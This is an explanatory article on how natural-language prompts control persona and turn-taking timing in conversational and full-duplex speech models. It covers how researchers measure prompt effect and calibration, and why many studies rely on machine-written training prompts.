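# Controlling conversational AI with natural-language instructions about persona and pacing, and what synthetic prompts can show about it

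## What a behavioural prompt is and how control is measured

A behavioural prompt is an instruction in ordinary language about how a computer system should behave in conversation, rather than what task it should do. "Summarise this contract" sets a task, whereas "You are a wise and friendly teacher" sets a persona, which is a character, role or manner for the system to keep up whatever the user says. Roy, Raiman and colleagues (2026), in *PersonaPlex*, used the teacher prompt as a fixed role when they trained a speech model at the chip maker NVIDIA. Other behavioural prompts concern pacing, meaning when and how fast a system speaks. Pacing includes the delay before replying, pauses, speaking rate, turn length and readiness to interrupt. Inoue, Elmers and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt-Guided Turn-Taking Prediction*, gave the pacing instruction "Before speaking, take a short pause and think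 carefully" to a model that predicts when each speaker will talk.

In a finished product, developers usually write such instructions and put them in the system prompt, the text that a model receives before the conversation starts and that should govern all its replies. Users write behavioural prompts too, in a settings page or in the middle of a conversation ("slow down a little"). In experiments, researchers often write the instruction instead, fill in a template, or have a language model write it.

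A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It receives the system prompt, the user's messages and its own earlier replies as one long sequence, and each new word depends on the whole sequence. An instruction at the top therefore makes some replies more likely and others less likely. It does not guarantee any particular reply, so anyone who relies on it has to measure its effect.

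### Voice systems and the timing of turns

Many voice systems are cascaded: speech recognition turns the user's audio into text, a language model writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads it aloud. Something outside the language model has to decide when the user has finished. The cascaded system built for *Prompts versus Rules* (Wang, Khasanova and colleagues, 2026) waits for 500 milliseconds of silence before it treats a turn as possibly over, and the models' processing time adds to that delay. A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. The one trained for *F-Actor* (Züfle, Klejch and colleagues, 2026) takes in two parallel streams of audio codes, one for the user and one for the system, and produces the next piece of its own stream about twelve times a second. That piece can be silence, so the model also predicts when to speak.

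Turn-taking is how speakers pass the right to speak between them. A backchannel is a short sound or word, such as "mm-hmm", that shows attention without taking the turn, whereas an interruption takes the turn from someone who is still speaking. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* (Levinson and Torreira, 2015) reports a typical gap between turns of about 200 milliseconds, with most transitions falling between 100 milliseconds of overlap and 500 milliseconds of silence. Yet preparing to say even one word takes 600 milliseconds or more, so people must start planning a reply while the other person is still talking. Gaps of 700 milliseconds or longer tend to go with unwelcome answers, such as refusals, and in experiments listeners began to infer trouble at around 600 milliseconds. An instruction to "pause before you answer" may therefore make a system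 sound reluctant as well as thoughtful.

Published figures for the gap between human speakers' turns differ, probably largely because researchers count different things. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009) compared ten languages. *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations* gives that study's mean gap before replies to yes/no questions as 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2022), in *From text to talk*, counted every transition in two-person stretches of talk across 24 languages and found a mean of 59 milliseconds. In their data, 46 per cent of turns began in slight overlap with the one before, and each overlap enters the average as a negative gap. Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues (2026), in *TURNBENCH*, recorded voice actors conversing in a studio. Excluding interruptions, the next speaker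 typically started 151 milliseconds before the current turn ended; where there was no overlap, the median gap was 380 milliseconds. Readers therefore can't interpret a claim that a machine replies "as fast as a person" without knowing which of these figures it uses.

The frequency of backchannels also varies between languages, so there is no single natural rate for a prompt to specify. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld found that sounds like "mm-hmm" made up 21 per cent of turns in stretches of Korean conversation where one person did most of the talking, and fewer than 10 per cent in comparable stretches of English.

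### Three claims that often run together

When researchers describe a system as controllable by instruction, they may be making any of three claims:

1. The prompt changes the behaviour.
2. The change matches the request, in direction and in amount.
3. The match holds for prompts and people that were not in the test.

Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. A voice system might speak more slowly whenever its prompt mentions patience, which establishes the first claim, but the change might be barely audible, which leaves the second in doubt. It might slow down by the right amount for forty test prompts from one source but not when a tired user types "hang on, let me think". Inoue and colleagues found that their model's timing shifted with its prompts, but they warn that their reliance on machine-written prompts might limit how far the result extends to real use.

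Wang and colleagues, who study how well developers can control the simulated callers used to test voice agents, stress that controllability is not the same as realistic speech. A system could produce exactly six backchannels, as requested, and put all of them in the wrong places.

### Prompt effect

The first claim calls for a comparison with and without the prompt. The simplest measure is the prompt effect:

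prompt effect = P(behaviour given the prompt) − P(behaviour without it)

Asking a model for what it already does shows no control, however high the final score. Suppose a developer adds "be polite" to the system prompt and finds that 95 per cent of replies are polite. If 94 per cent were polite before, the instruction contributed one percentage point.

The subtraction is meaningful only if nothing else changes between the two conditions. For example, *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) posed the same moral questionnaire items, word for word, with and without a short persona description in the system prompt. With the description, the answers of three models that had passed the study's attention checks shifted far towards the persona. The answers of models that had failed the checks did not change at all, which the prompted answers alone could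 not have shown.

The same subtraction works on average scores. In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested small open models on requests about sentiment (such as enthusiasm), personality (such as autonomy) and language features (such as redundancy). They scored each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the requested quality. The table gives their averages for one model, Gemma-2-9B, on the broadest kind of request, with the difference in the last column.

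| Domain | Score without prompt | Score with prompt | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 1.40 | 2.87 | 1.47 |
| Personality | 0.45 | 2.57 | 2.12 |
| Language features | 1.16 | 2.53 | 1.37 |

Personality is by far the easiest of the three to control when judged by the prompt effect. Sentiment looks easiest by the prompted score only because it started from a higher baseline.

A high baseline also limits how much a prompt can achieve. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024) built this limit into their measure in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*. They placed statements typical of a trait in the system prompt as "principles", then asked the model whether it would say other statements about the same trait. Their steerability index takes the distance from the model's unprompted behaviour to the most extreme behaviour possible, subtracts the distance that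 remains after prompting, and divides by the full range between the two extremes. If the behaviour is treated as a single probability, the index reduces to the prompt effect. A model that already gives the agreeable answer 90 per cent of the time can then move at most 0.1 towards agreeableness, but up to 0.9 away from it.

A small prompt effect can therefore mean that the model's behaviour was already at the limit in the prompted direction, or that it could have shifted further but did not. Miehling and colleagues found both: many models had skewed baselines, and many shifted more readily in one direction than the other. Readers can tell these cases apart only if a study reports its baseline.

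### Correlation and calibration

Testing the second claim, that the change matches the request, requires two statistics. Correlation shows whether asking for more of a behaviour produces more of it. Calibration shows whether the realised rate, meaning how often the behaviour occurs, equals the requested rate.

Suppose the prompts for four conversations ask for 2, 4, 6 and 8 backchannels, and the system produces 1, 2, 3 and 4. The correlation is 1, the highest possible value, although the system produced only half the requested number each time. Pearson's r, the usual coefficient, does not change when all the outputs are multiplied by the same positive number, so it does not measure this shortfall. Conversely, a system that produces 5 backchannels in every conversation matches the average request exactly, even though its output does not vary with the prompt.

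Züfle and colleagues put exact backchannel counts into their prompts and report a correlation of 0.54 between the number requested and the number produced. They add that the model consistently produced fewer than requested, and that the number works mainly as a signal to produce more or fewer.

Calibration also requires a request that specifies an amount, and ordinary language often doesn't. The word "calm", for example, doesn't specify a number of pauses. Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, had this problem with prompts to make a text "slightly" or "much" more formal. To avoid penalising a model for a vague prompt, they sorted both requests and results into the bands that those words implied. They still expected some error because a model may interpret "slightly" differently.

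Their framework also separates changing a text by the wrong amount from changing it in ways nobody requested. It places each text as a point in a space whose axes are measurable qualities, such as formality and length. Suppose a user asks for formality to rise by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the rewrite raises it by only 0.2 and also raises length by 0.15. Miscalibration is the missing 0.2 divided by the requested 0.4, or 0.5. The side effect, which a test of formality alone would miss, is the unrequested 0.15 divided by the total straight-line movement of 0.25, or 0.6.

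### Who does the scoring

All of these measures assume that someone can tell whether the behaviour occurred, which is difficult even for backchannels. When three people labelled each stretch of speech for Jiang and colleagues, most of the cases without a consensus were about the label, such as whether an overlapping sound was a backchannel, an interruption or a new turn, rather than the timing. Software also miscounts. When Züfle and colleagues ran their detector on reference dialogues, its counts correlated with the known counts at 0.92 for backchannels but only 0.74 for interruptions. Counting errors therefore probably explain some of what looks like weak control in speech models.

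There is no obvious way to count qualities such as warmth or patience, so many researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output against written criteria. They do so mostly for practical reasons. In a check by Züfle and colleagues, human raters needed almost an hour each to score 60 dialogues for how well they fitted the story in the prompt. The judge ranked the three sets of dialogues in the same order as the raters did, but a random ordering of three sets would match one time in six. The judge agreed moderately with the raters on individual dialogues (a rank correlation of 0.51), about as well as the raters agreed with one another. Its average scores were roughly 0.3 points lower than theirs on a five-point scale.

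Subtracting the score without the prompt removes a constant offset of that kind, but not an error that depends on the prompt. For example, a judge that is shown the requested persona could give credit for a few stock phrases. Pacing is also hard to judge from a plain transcript, which omits the pauses. Chang and colleagues used fixed formulas for their main scores, such as word counts and a standard reading-difficulty index, so that evaluator errors would not be mistaken for model failures. However, such formulas cover only qualities that someone has already worked out how to compute.

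### Why researchers use synthetic prompts

A synthetic prompt is one that a language model wrote, or that a researcher filled into a template, rather than one from a person who wanted the behaviour. Researchers use synthetic prompts mainly because recordings of human conversation do not include instructions. To train or test a model on pairs of instruction and behaviour, they have to add the instructions afterwards. Roy and colleagues used a language model to write prompts for 7,303 recorded telephone conversations. These ranged from "You enjoy having a good conversation" to a short biography with a home city, a job and a dislike of meetings. Inoue and colleagues had a language model write pacing instructions from the timing of the speech.

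Coverage is another reason. Chang and colleagues point out that logs of real requests contain mostly common ones. People often want a text "more formal and longer" but rarely "more formal but shorter", and a template can sample both equally. A template can also state exact numbers, which makes calibration easy to compute. The prompts of Züfle and colleagues contain lines such as "backchannels: 9", which hardly any user would write. A prompt that a language model derives from a recording describes a conversation that has already happened, which can make control look better than it is, whereas a person who wants a patient teacher has to write the request before the lesson starts.

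## How a written instruction changes when a system speaks

A Kyoto University model built by Inoue and colleagues uses written instructions only to control timing. They describe it as the first, to their knowledge, to direct turn-taking predictions with text. The model takes in the audio of a conversation and continuously estimates who will be talking over the next two seconds. The instruction changes this estimate, which a voice system can use to decide when to start its reply. The model itself does not write replies or produce speech.

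### Predicting the next two seconds

The simplest way to time a reply is to wait for a silence of fixed length. No fixed length works well because, as Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) explain in *Voice Activity Projection*, silences within a speaker's turn are often longer than silences between turns. A short threshold therefore interrupts people who have only paused, while a long one delays every reply. A developer could implement the instruction "be patient" by lengthening the threshold, but the system would then wait longer after finished sentences as well as unfinished ones.

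Their alternative, voice activity projection (VAP), predicts when each person will be speaking. Training needs no human labels, because the rest of the recording shows what happened next. In the Kyoto version, the model receives two audio channels, one for each participant. It divides the next two seconds of each channel into four bins: 0 to 200 milliseconds, 200 to 600, 600 to 1,200 and 1,200 to 2,000. The later bins are longer because the further future is harder to predict. Each bin counts as either speech or silence. *TurnNat* (Zhang, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) uses the same bins and counts one as speech if the person is talking for more than half of it.

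Four bins for each of the two speakers make eight yes-or-no values, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns. In the pattern below, where 1 stands for speech and 0 for silence, the user finishes almost immediately, both are briefly silent, and then the system starts talking.

| Speaker | 0–200 ms | 200–600 ms | 600–1,200 ms | 1,200–2,000 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| System | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

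The model gives each of the 256 patterns a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. Earlier models predicted each bin separately, which left their output ambiguous. For example, a probability of 0.5 for all eight bins could mean that one person will talk for the whole two seconds, with each person equally likely to be the speaker. It could also mean that every pattern is equally likely, including absurd ones in which both people start and stop in alternate bins. Probabilities for whole patterns distinguish the two cases.

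Ekstedt and Skantze compared the two designs on recorded telephone conversations. The advantage of whole patterns was clearest for backchannels, which depend on both speakers at once because one person says "mm-hmm" while the other carries on. The score for predicting an upcoming backchannel rose from 0.685 to 0.723, where 1 is perfect. The two designs did not differ significantly in predicting who would speak next after a silence had begun.

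It is awkward to act on 256 probabilities, so Inoue and colleagues combine them into two figures for each participant. The first, p_now, represents predicted speech in the next 600 milliseconds (the first two bins), and the second, p_future, represents predicted speech from 600 to 2,000 milliseconds. A developer still has to write a rule for acting on these figures, such as "start speaking when the system's p_now rises above the user's".

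### Joining the prompt to the audio

A network that processes audio cannot use a sentence directly, so Inoue and colleagues first pass the instruction through an embedding model, which turns it into a list of 1,792 numbers. Sentences with similar meanings get similar lists, which makes free wording possible. "Answer quickly" may work even if the training data contained only "respond without delay", as long as the two lists are close. Casual or unusual phrasing could produce a list further from any in the training data, which would make its effect harder to predict.

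The audio and the prompt pass through the network in this order:

1. A pre-trained encoder converts each participant's audio into a series of feature vectors, one for each short time frame. Its parameters stay fixed during training.
2. The network attaches that participant's prompt embedding to every frame, and a linear layer compresses the result to the size that the next stage accepts.
3. A transformer (the type of network behind most language models) relates each participant's frames to one another, separately for each channel.
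4. The network attaches the prompt embedding to every frame a second time, and another linear layer compresses the result.
5. A further transformer relates the two participants' frames to each other, and the predictions come from its output.

The first attachment lets the instruction affect how the network processes one person's speech, such as how much weight it gives a pause. The second comes just before the network combines the two channels, the step where it can predict who will speak next. Inoue and colleagues give the same general reason for using both, but did not test a version with only one.

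Each participant has a separate prompt. In a product, a developer or user would choose the system's prompt. The user's prompt would describe how that user tends to take turns, and a person or a system would have to write it. Inoue and colleagues suggest that a future system could infer it, perhaps from the user's age or personality, but they warn that such guesses could introduce stereotypes.

During training, the network adjusts its parameters to reduce a total error, or loss, with three parts:

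L = L_vap + L_vad + L_prompt

L_vap is large when the model gave a low probability to the pattern that occurred. L_vad measures errors in detecting who is currently speaking, an easier task that Inoue and colleagues keep from the original design. L_prompt is the mean squared difference between each participant's prompt embedding and a reconstruction of it, which an extra output layer produces from the network's final representation.

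The third term trains the network to reconstruct the prompt, because it could otherwise learn to ignore it. The audio changes from frame to frame and is enough for fairly good predictions, whereas the prompt stays constant. To reconstruct the prompt at the output, the network has to preserve information about it through every stage. However, it could do this and still base its timing almost entirely on the audio.

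The third term may also have less influence than the formula suggests. The embeddings are normalised, which usually means that the squares of their 1,792 numbers add up to 1. If the loss averages the error over all of these numbers, an all-zero reconstruction would have a loss of only about 0.0006, compared with more than 2 for L_vap. Inoue and colleagues did not report results without the third term, so its contribution is unknown.

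### Where the training instructions came from

The recordings total about 953.5 hours of Japanese dialogue from three collections. The largest collection is new and contains 803 hours of free conversation over an online meeting tool, in 2,166 dialogues among 109 people. Another 115.5 hours are simulated conversations between travel agents and customers. In the remaining 35 hours or so, people talk with an android called ERICA while a hidden human operator controls it. These dialogues include job interviews and sessions in which ERICA mainly listened.

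To obtain pacing instructions for these recordings, Inoue and colleagues cut the audio into 20-second segments and gave the language model GPT-4.1 only the start and end time of every utterance in each segment, without the words or the sound. GPT-4.1 first wrote an impression of each speaker, based on features such as how much the person spoke and how long they took to begin, and then an instruction that would lead an AI system to mimic that style. In the published example, the impression describes someone who speaks rarely but at length, after distinct pauses. The instruction begins "Please speak calmly, with deliberate pauses, delivering substantial content at once."

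There were too many instructions for anyone to write by hand. If the segments do not overlap, 953.5 hours come to roughly 170,000 segments, each with two speakers and so two instructions.

Twenty seconds is a short time to observe a speaking style, though. Someone telling a story may do nearly all the talking for 20 seconds and then mostly listen for the next minute. An instruction written from the first stretch would be the opposite of one written from the second, even though the speaker's habits had not changed. The model may therefore learn to associate "speak at length" partly with a phase of the conversation and only partly with a manner of speaking.

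Other developers have described style over longer stretches. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Proactive Spoken Turns via a Generalized Style-Aware Full-Duplex Framework*, built a turn controller that also takes a written style instruction. They used 2,981 hours of English audio, nearly all of it from real conversations, and computed statistics for each conversation, such as the ratio of interruptions to ordinary turns. From these they assigned each conversation one of five turn-taking styles, from "patient" to "assertive", and one of five backchannel styles. A language model, GPT-5.2, then put the definitions of the styles into words. Such an instruction describes a category that many conversations share, so it contains much less detail about any one of them.

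Lee, Andrist and colleagues (2026), in *RESPOND*, left out language altogether and gave designers two numerical dials, one for backchannels and one for how readily the system tries to take the floor. During training, the backchannel dial reflects the proportion of the whole conversation that a participant spent backchannelling:

c_bc = frames in which the participant backchannels ÷ all frames in the conversation

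In many conversations this figure was below 0.15, so Lee and colleagues converted the values into ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1. A setting of 0.8 therefore means "more backchannels than about 80 per cent of the participants in the data", not backchannels for 80 per cent of the time. A dial avoids the question of what "calm" means, and its scale has a definite reference point. But it can express only what its designers chose to measure, whereas in a sentence a user can at least ask for a pause before difficult answers and none before easy ones. A model trained on 20-second summaries of timing probably could not obey such a conditional request, since the summaries contain nothing about how difficult an answer was.

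### What the prediction scores measure

Inoue and colleagues randomly split their data by session into 80 per cent for training, 10 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing. They then compared their model with the original VAP design, which takes no prompt. They used instructions generated by GPT-4.1 for both training and testing.

With prompts, the loss on the 256 patterns fell from 2.431 to 2.346. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is standard, the typical probability given to the pattern that occurred rose from about 8.8 to 9.6 per cent. A blind guess would give it 0.4 per cent, so most of the predictive power comes from the audio, and the prompt adds a little.

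In the other test, the model has to predict, when both people are silent, whether the other person will take the turn (a shift) or the previous speaker will continue (a hold). Holds are much more common than shifts, so a model that always predicted a hold could look accurate. The test therefore uses balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on shifts and holds and would give such a model only 50 per cent. The original design scored 77.17 per cent and the prompted model 79.80, a gain of 2.63 percentage points. Inoue and colleagues give one figure for each model and no range, so it is hard to judge how much the gap would vary if they trained both again.

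These scores measure how well the models predicted what the recorded people did, not how well an instruction controls when a system speaks. They show that the instructions contain useful information about timing and that the network can extract it. That is not very surprising, because GPT-4.1 wrote each test instruction from the timing of the same segment on which the model was then scored. The difference of 2.63 percentage points is between the accuracy of two models, so it doesn't measure a prompt's effect on how often or how soon a system speaks.

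The data was divided randomly by session, and the 109 people in the online collection took part in about 40 dialogues each on average, so most of them are almost certainly in both the training and the test data. The model may have learned some individuals' habits, so the test also provides little evidence of how well it would do with new speakers.

### Swapping the prompts

The evidence closest to control is a demonstration by Inoue and colleagues. They used one person's channel from a test recording as the user and replaced the other channel with silence, to represent a system that had not yet spoken. They gave the user the prompt about pausing and thinking carefully. The system's prompt told it to respond immediately after the other person finished, to speak more often and to take the lead. The model predicted that the system would take turns often and with little delay.

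They then swapped the two prompts and kept the audio the same. With the system now instructed to be slow and deliberate, the model predicted fewer system turns. For this recording at least, changing the prompts changed the predicted behaviour in the requested direction.

The result comes from one illustrated example, without figures for the whole test set, so readers cannot tell how often swapping the prompts has this effect or how large the change usually is. The swap also changed the user's prompt from deliberate to eager when it changed the system's from eager to deliberate. A model that predicts an eager user will keep talking would predict fewer system turns for that reason alone. Changing only the system's prompt would separate the two explanations, and this could be done automatically for every test recording.

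The silent channel also complicates the demonstration. The user's recorded speech continued regardless of what the model predicted. In a live conversation, the system would start talking when the model predicted its turn, and the user would react by stopping, continuing or perhaps objecting. After the first predicted turn, the audio therefore no longer matches a conversation that could have happened with that system.

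A fuller test would also have to define success. Most automatic measures give higher scores to timing that resembles ordinary conversation, but a person who asks for unusual pacing wants something different. For example, the TurnNat score of Zhang and colleagues is higher when a VAP-style model trained on natural dialogue assigns the timing a higher probability. To check the score, they created deliberately unnatural clips, some by delaying a reply by 1.2 to 2.0 seconds. A system that correctly obeyed "pause and think before you answer" could produce a similar delay and score lower as a result.

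### From a prediction to a spoken reply

Inoue and colleagues did not connect the prompted model to a working system, so nobody held a live conversation with it. Members of the group have run ordinary, unprompted VAP in public. *A Noise-Robust Turn-Taking System for Real-World Dialogue Robots* (Inoue, Okafuji and colleagues, 2025) compared a VAP robot with a more conventional one in a shopping mall. A second mall experiment, in January 2026, gives a good idea of what would happen to a pacing instruction in practice. *Low-Latency Turn-Taking via Context-Aware Preface Generation* (Okafuji, Inoue and Ohira, 2026) used a small humanoid robot that gave visitors directions. VAP determined when the robot should take its turn, but when the prediction was uncertain, the robot relied on the speech recogniser's final output instead.

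The robot sometimes gave only its main answer, sometimes said a fixed filler such as "I see" first, and sometimes began with a short phrase that fitted the request. For example, a visitor who mentioned McDonald's might hear "The burger shop, ..." while the robot prepared the rest. The table shows the average delays in seconds.

| Condition | Delay before first sound | Gap before main answer |
|---|---|---|
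| Main answer only | 2.45 | – |
| Fixed filler first | 0.94 | 0.74 |
| Fitted phrase first | 1.15 | 0.43 |

VAP triggered nearly three quarters of the replies in the first condition, but those replies began 2.20 seconds after the visitor stopped speaking, on average, probably because the language model was still producing the answer. When the robot had a fixed filler ready, the corresponding delay was 0.68 seconds.

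Instructions to slow down are therefore likely to work better than instructions to speed up. A cascaded system can obey "take your time" by waiting, but it can obey "respond immediately" only if its reply is ready in time, and changing the turn-taking prediction doesn't make the reply ready any sooner. If the Kyoto model had controlled the robot, an eager prompt might have made the predicted turn half a second earlier without changing what visitors heard. A filler lets the system make a sound sooner, but the person still has to wait for the answer.

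It is also unclear whether visitors would have noticed a modest change. Okafuji and colleagues collected 30 questionnaires in each condition on pacing, naturalness, appropriateness and overall satisfaction. They found no significant differences between conditions, even though the first sound came about a second and a half sooner with a filler. They caution that the sample was too small to show that the conditions were equivalent.

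### What the Kyoto group has and has not tested since

Inoue and colleagues call their reliance on machine-written prompts an artificial scenario and say that practical use would require feedback from users or developers. They leave checking whether the generated prompts are appropriate to future work, so they had not yet established that a person who read one of GPT-4.1's instructions and listened to the matching segment would agree that the two belonged together. The paper says only that the team prepared the pair of prompts in the swap demonstration, so it is not entirely clear who wrote them, but their style is close to that of the generated ones.

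The group has since worked mostly on other problems. *Multilingual and Continuous Backchannel Prediction* (Inoue, Elmers and colleagues, 2025), written for the 2026 IWSDS workshop on spoken dialogue systems, involves no written instructions. It describes VAP-based models trained on about 300 hours of Japanese, English and Chinese conversation. The results still bear on the prompted model, because that model was trained only on Japanese. A model trained on Japanese backchannels scored 33.3 out of 100 on Japanese, but 15.4 on English and 10.3 on Chinese. One reason is probably that customs differ, since 69 per cent of the Japanese backchannels began while the other person was still speaking, compared with 47 per cent of the Chinese ones. "Show that you are listening, but do not interrupt" would call for different timing in Japanese and Chinese, and a model trained on one language cannot be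 expected to have learned the timing of the other.

In *Does listening matter?* (August 2026), Inoue, Kato and colleagues added backchannels and nodding to an AI clone, a system that imitates a particular person's voice and replies, and tested it with 35 live participants. The participants found the clone more attentive with these behaviours and had a stronger sense of talking with the real person. The study supports the view that people notice such behaviour, but because prediction models controlled the timing in real time, it does not test whether an instruction can adjust it.

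The group also distributes its models for predicting turn-taking, backchannels and nodding as free software (MaAI-Kyoto, 2025). The project page, which records a new version in April 2026, describes the turn-taking model as the original VAP "as is". It lists no version that accepts a prompt, so developers who want to try their own instructions on the Kyoto design would not find one ready to use there.

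The group does not appear to have published any test of the prompted model with instructions that people wrote for it. Two other recent projects on instructed timing do not use human-written instructions either. Pan and colleagues use GPT-5.2 to word theirs, and *Instruct-FD* (Tang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests full-duplex models with instructions built from templates.

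## How speech models take on a role and a conversational style

The Kyoto model predicts only when a system should speak. A full-duplex model such as PersonaPlex produces the words, voice and timing together, and a single prompt may have to influence all three. In tests so far, written prompts have clearly changed what such models say but have had much less effect on when they speak. The training conversations probably explain much of this difference.

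### How the role enters the model

Roy and colleagues built PersonaPlex from Moshi, an open full-duplex model from the laboratory Kyutai. Moshi works in steps of 80 milliseconds and handles three channels at each step: the user's audio, the agent's audio, and a text channel with the words that the agent is speaking. It has one fixed voice and one fixed role. To make both adjustable, the team fills the channels with a prompt before the conversation begins:

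1. A short voice recording goes onto the agent's audio channel, while the agent's text channel contains only padding.
2. The text of the role goes onto the agent's text channel, one token (a word or part of a word) per step, while the agent's audio channel stays silent.
3. During both stages, a steady 440 Hz tone takes the place of the user's audio. Special markers show where the prompt ends.

The role therefore sits where the agent's own words would normally be, and the model continues from it as it would from anything the agent had already said. The voice sample works the same way. This method needs no change to Moshi's architecture, but it uses up part of the sequence. A role of 125 tokens occupies as many steps as ten seconds of conversation, and the longest training sequences lasted about 164 seconds.

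F-Actor, the model that Züfle and colleagues prompt with exact backchannel counts, starts instead from a small text model, Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters. The written prompt comes before the audio, as it would in a text chat, and the voice enters as a summary of five seconds of speech. At each later step the model receives four audio codes for the user (u₁ to u₄) and four for the system (s₁ to s₄). Each code has its own lookup table, E, which converts it into a list of numbers, and the model adds the eight lists together:

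x = E₁(u₁) + E₂(u₂) + E₃(u₃) + E₄(u₄) + E₅(s₁) + E₆(s₂) + E₇(s₃) + E₈(s₄)

The result, x, is a list of numbers as long as the one that represents a single written word, so the text model can process a moment of two-way audio as if it were another word. In most versions, the model also writes out the system's words, and x then includes a ninth list for that text. Züfle and colleagues left the audio encoder unchanged, which kept training to two days on four graphics processors.

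*CharDuplex* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between a language model and a speech module. The language model receives a character description and the user's speech, and produces text with markers for the start and end of each turn. The speech module turns that text into audio but does not receive the character description. The description can therefore change what a reply says and when it begins, but it cannot directly make the voice slower or more weary.

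### What the training examples teach

Unlike the Kyoto model, PersonaPlex has no extra training term for reconstructing the prompt, and Roy and colleagues leave the prompt out of the training loss altogether. The model learns to use a role only as far as the role helps it predict the conversation that follows, so what it learns depends heavily on what the training prompts contain.

For the version in their main experiments, the team used 105,410 customer-service dialogues (1,840 hours) and 39,322 question-and-answer dialogues (410 hours). Language models wrote all the transcripts, and speech synthesis produced the audio. For the service dialogues, the team chose a type of business and a situation such as a refund, and had a language model expand them into a conversation and a matching role. The roles contain many specific facts. Roy, Raiman and colleagues quote one on the project's web page,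 *NVIDIA PersonaPlex*. It names a waste-collection company, an agent and a customer, and gives the date of the next pickup and the price of a compost bin. When such details come up in the dialogue, a model that uses the prompt can predict them far better than one that doesn't.

The question-and-answer dialogues, by contrast, all have the same prompt about a wise and friendly teacher. The model can learn from this prompt which kind of conversation to produce, but not what would change if the teacher were stern. None of the training prompts that Roy and colleagues publish mentions pauses, speaking rate or interruptions, so the model had little opportunity to connect such words with timing.

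A Scale AI benchmark suggests that training a speech model on roles does not give it a general ability to change its delivery on request. In *SteerDuplex* (Tyagi, Selvakumar and colleagues, 2026), users asked aloud for a certain tone, persona, accent or speed while also setting a task. PersonaPlex met all the criteria for how the reply should sound in 16.4 per cent of cases, slightly fewer than Moshi, the model it was built from (20.6 per cent). SteerDuplex, which was also built from Moshi but was trained on examples of requested delivery, reached 65.1 per cent. The comparison somewhat disadvantages PersonaPlex, which was trained to take its role from a written prompt rather than a user's spoken request.

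The data for CharDuplex contains much more about character. Wu and colleagues took descriptions of 70 characters from existing collections and used a language model to write 40,608 dialogues, about 580 for each character. A second model checked that the description or the earlier conversation supported each claim, and corrected or rejected dialogues that failed. A third model, acting as judge, passed 93.7 per cent of dialogues with these checks, compared with 65.6 per cent without them.

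However, the pacing in these dialogues depends little on the characters. Wu and colleagues added backchannels, thinking pauses and interruptions after the words were final, using fixed rules to generate possible positions and a language model to choose among them. Only the user pauses to think or interrupts, so the dialogues include no impatient character who cuts in and no hesitant one who takes time to reply.

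### How well the models keep to a role

To test PersonaPlex, Roy and colleagues wrote 350 questions, seven for each of 50 service roles. In one role the agent works for a health insurer, and the prompt gives the customer's social security number, the prices of three plans and an enrolment time of 48 hours. The caller asks which company this is, then reads out the social security number with one digit wrong. In other questions the caller asks for cover that starts the same afternoon, complains that insurance is a waste of time, or asks about repairs to household appliances. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored the answers.

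| System | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini Live (Google) | 4.73 |
| PersonaPlex | 4.48 |
| Freeze-Omni | 4.02 |
| Qwen-2.5-Omni | 2.76 |
| Moshi | 1.75 |

The gap between Moshi and PersonaPlex reflects the combined effect of the new training and the prompt. Roy and colleagues did not test PersonaPlex without its roles, so the gap doesn't show the effect of the prompt alone. The model scored 4.20 with a quarter of the training data, so it learned the basic skill quickly.

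The seven questions mostly test how the agent uses facts. Six concern information in the role or requests that the agent cannot meet, and only the one with a rude caller tests the agent's manner. Each question also stands alone, so a high score does not show whether the agent can stay in its role during a longer conversation.

SpeechRole-Eval, an existing benchmark for spoken role-play, puts more weight on character. Wu and colleagues report average scores on it of 0.785 for CharDuplex, 0.651 for PersonaPlex and 0.793 for Gemini. PersonaPlex scored fairly well on following role-play instructions (0.750) but much lower on keeping the character's personality consistent (0.552). CharDuplex scored 0.738 on personality, as one would expect from the difference in training data.

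CharDuplex also had a final stage of practice with a user simulator, a language model that plays the human user. Recorded users cannot react to what a model says, so Wu and colleagues had the simulator respond as the conversation unfolded. Time advanced in steps of 160 milliseconds. At each step the simulator received only the part of the reply that a listener would have heard by then, and it could decide to interrupt. Speech synthesis turned its words into audio for CharDuplex. Each conversation lasted up to 41.6 seconds and then earned a reward with four parts:

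R = r_int + r_char + r_resp + r_yield

Language models scored how well the conversation went (r_int) and how well the replies fitted the character (r_char). The other two parts of the reward were based on timing. r_resp rewarded replying quickly, and r_yield rewarded stopping quickly when the user interrupted. Training then made replies from the better-rewarded conversations more likely.

This stage raised the SpeechRole-Eval average only from 0.777 to 0.785. Wu and colleagues give no range for either figure, so the gain could be partly due to chance. Nearly all of the model's skill at playing characters came from the written dialogues.

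The reward for a quick reply also conflicts with any prompt that asks for a slow one. For a delay of d seconds after the user finishes, it is:

r_resp = max(0, 1 − d/2)

An instant reply earns a reward of 1, a reply after one second earns 0.5, and a reply after two seconds earns 0. The formula is the same for every character, and the judge that scores character is instructed to ignore timing. A model playing a philosopher who is described as pausing before answering would therefore lose reward for following the description.

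### Holding a role in speech and in text

Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), at the Korean institute KAIST, made holding a role harder by removing the scripted questions. In *Conversation Is a Two-Body Problem*, they connected pairs of full-duplex models so that each received the other's audio directly. Each model had a private role in a shared situation, such as a doctor or a patient in an examination room, and each pair talked for one minute. The team recorded 7,560 conversations across seven kinds of task. A language model, Claude Opus-5, then judged from the transcripts whether each model had behaved as its role required. On a sample of 140 cases, it agreed with the majority of five human experts 89 per cent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with one another.

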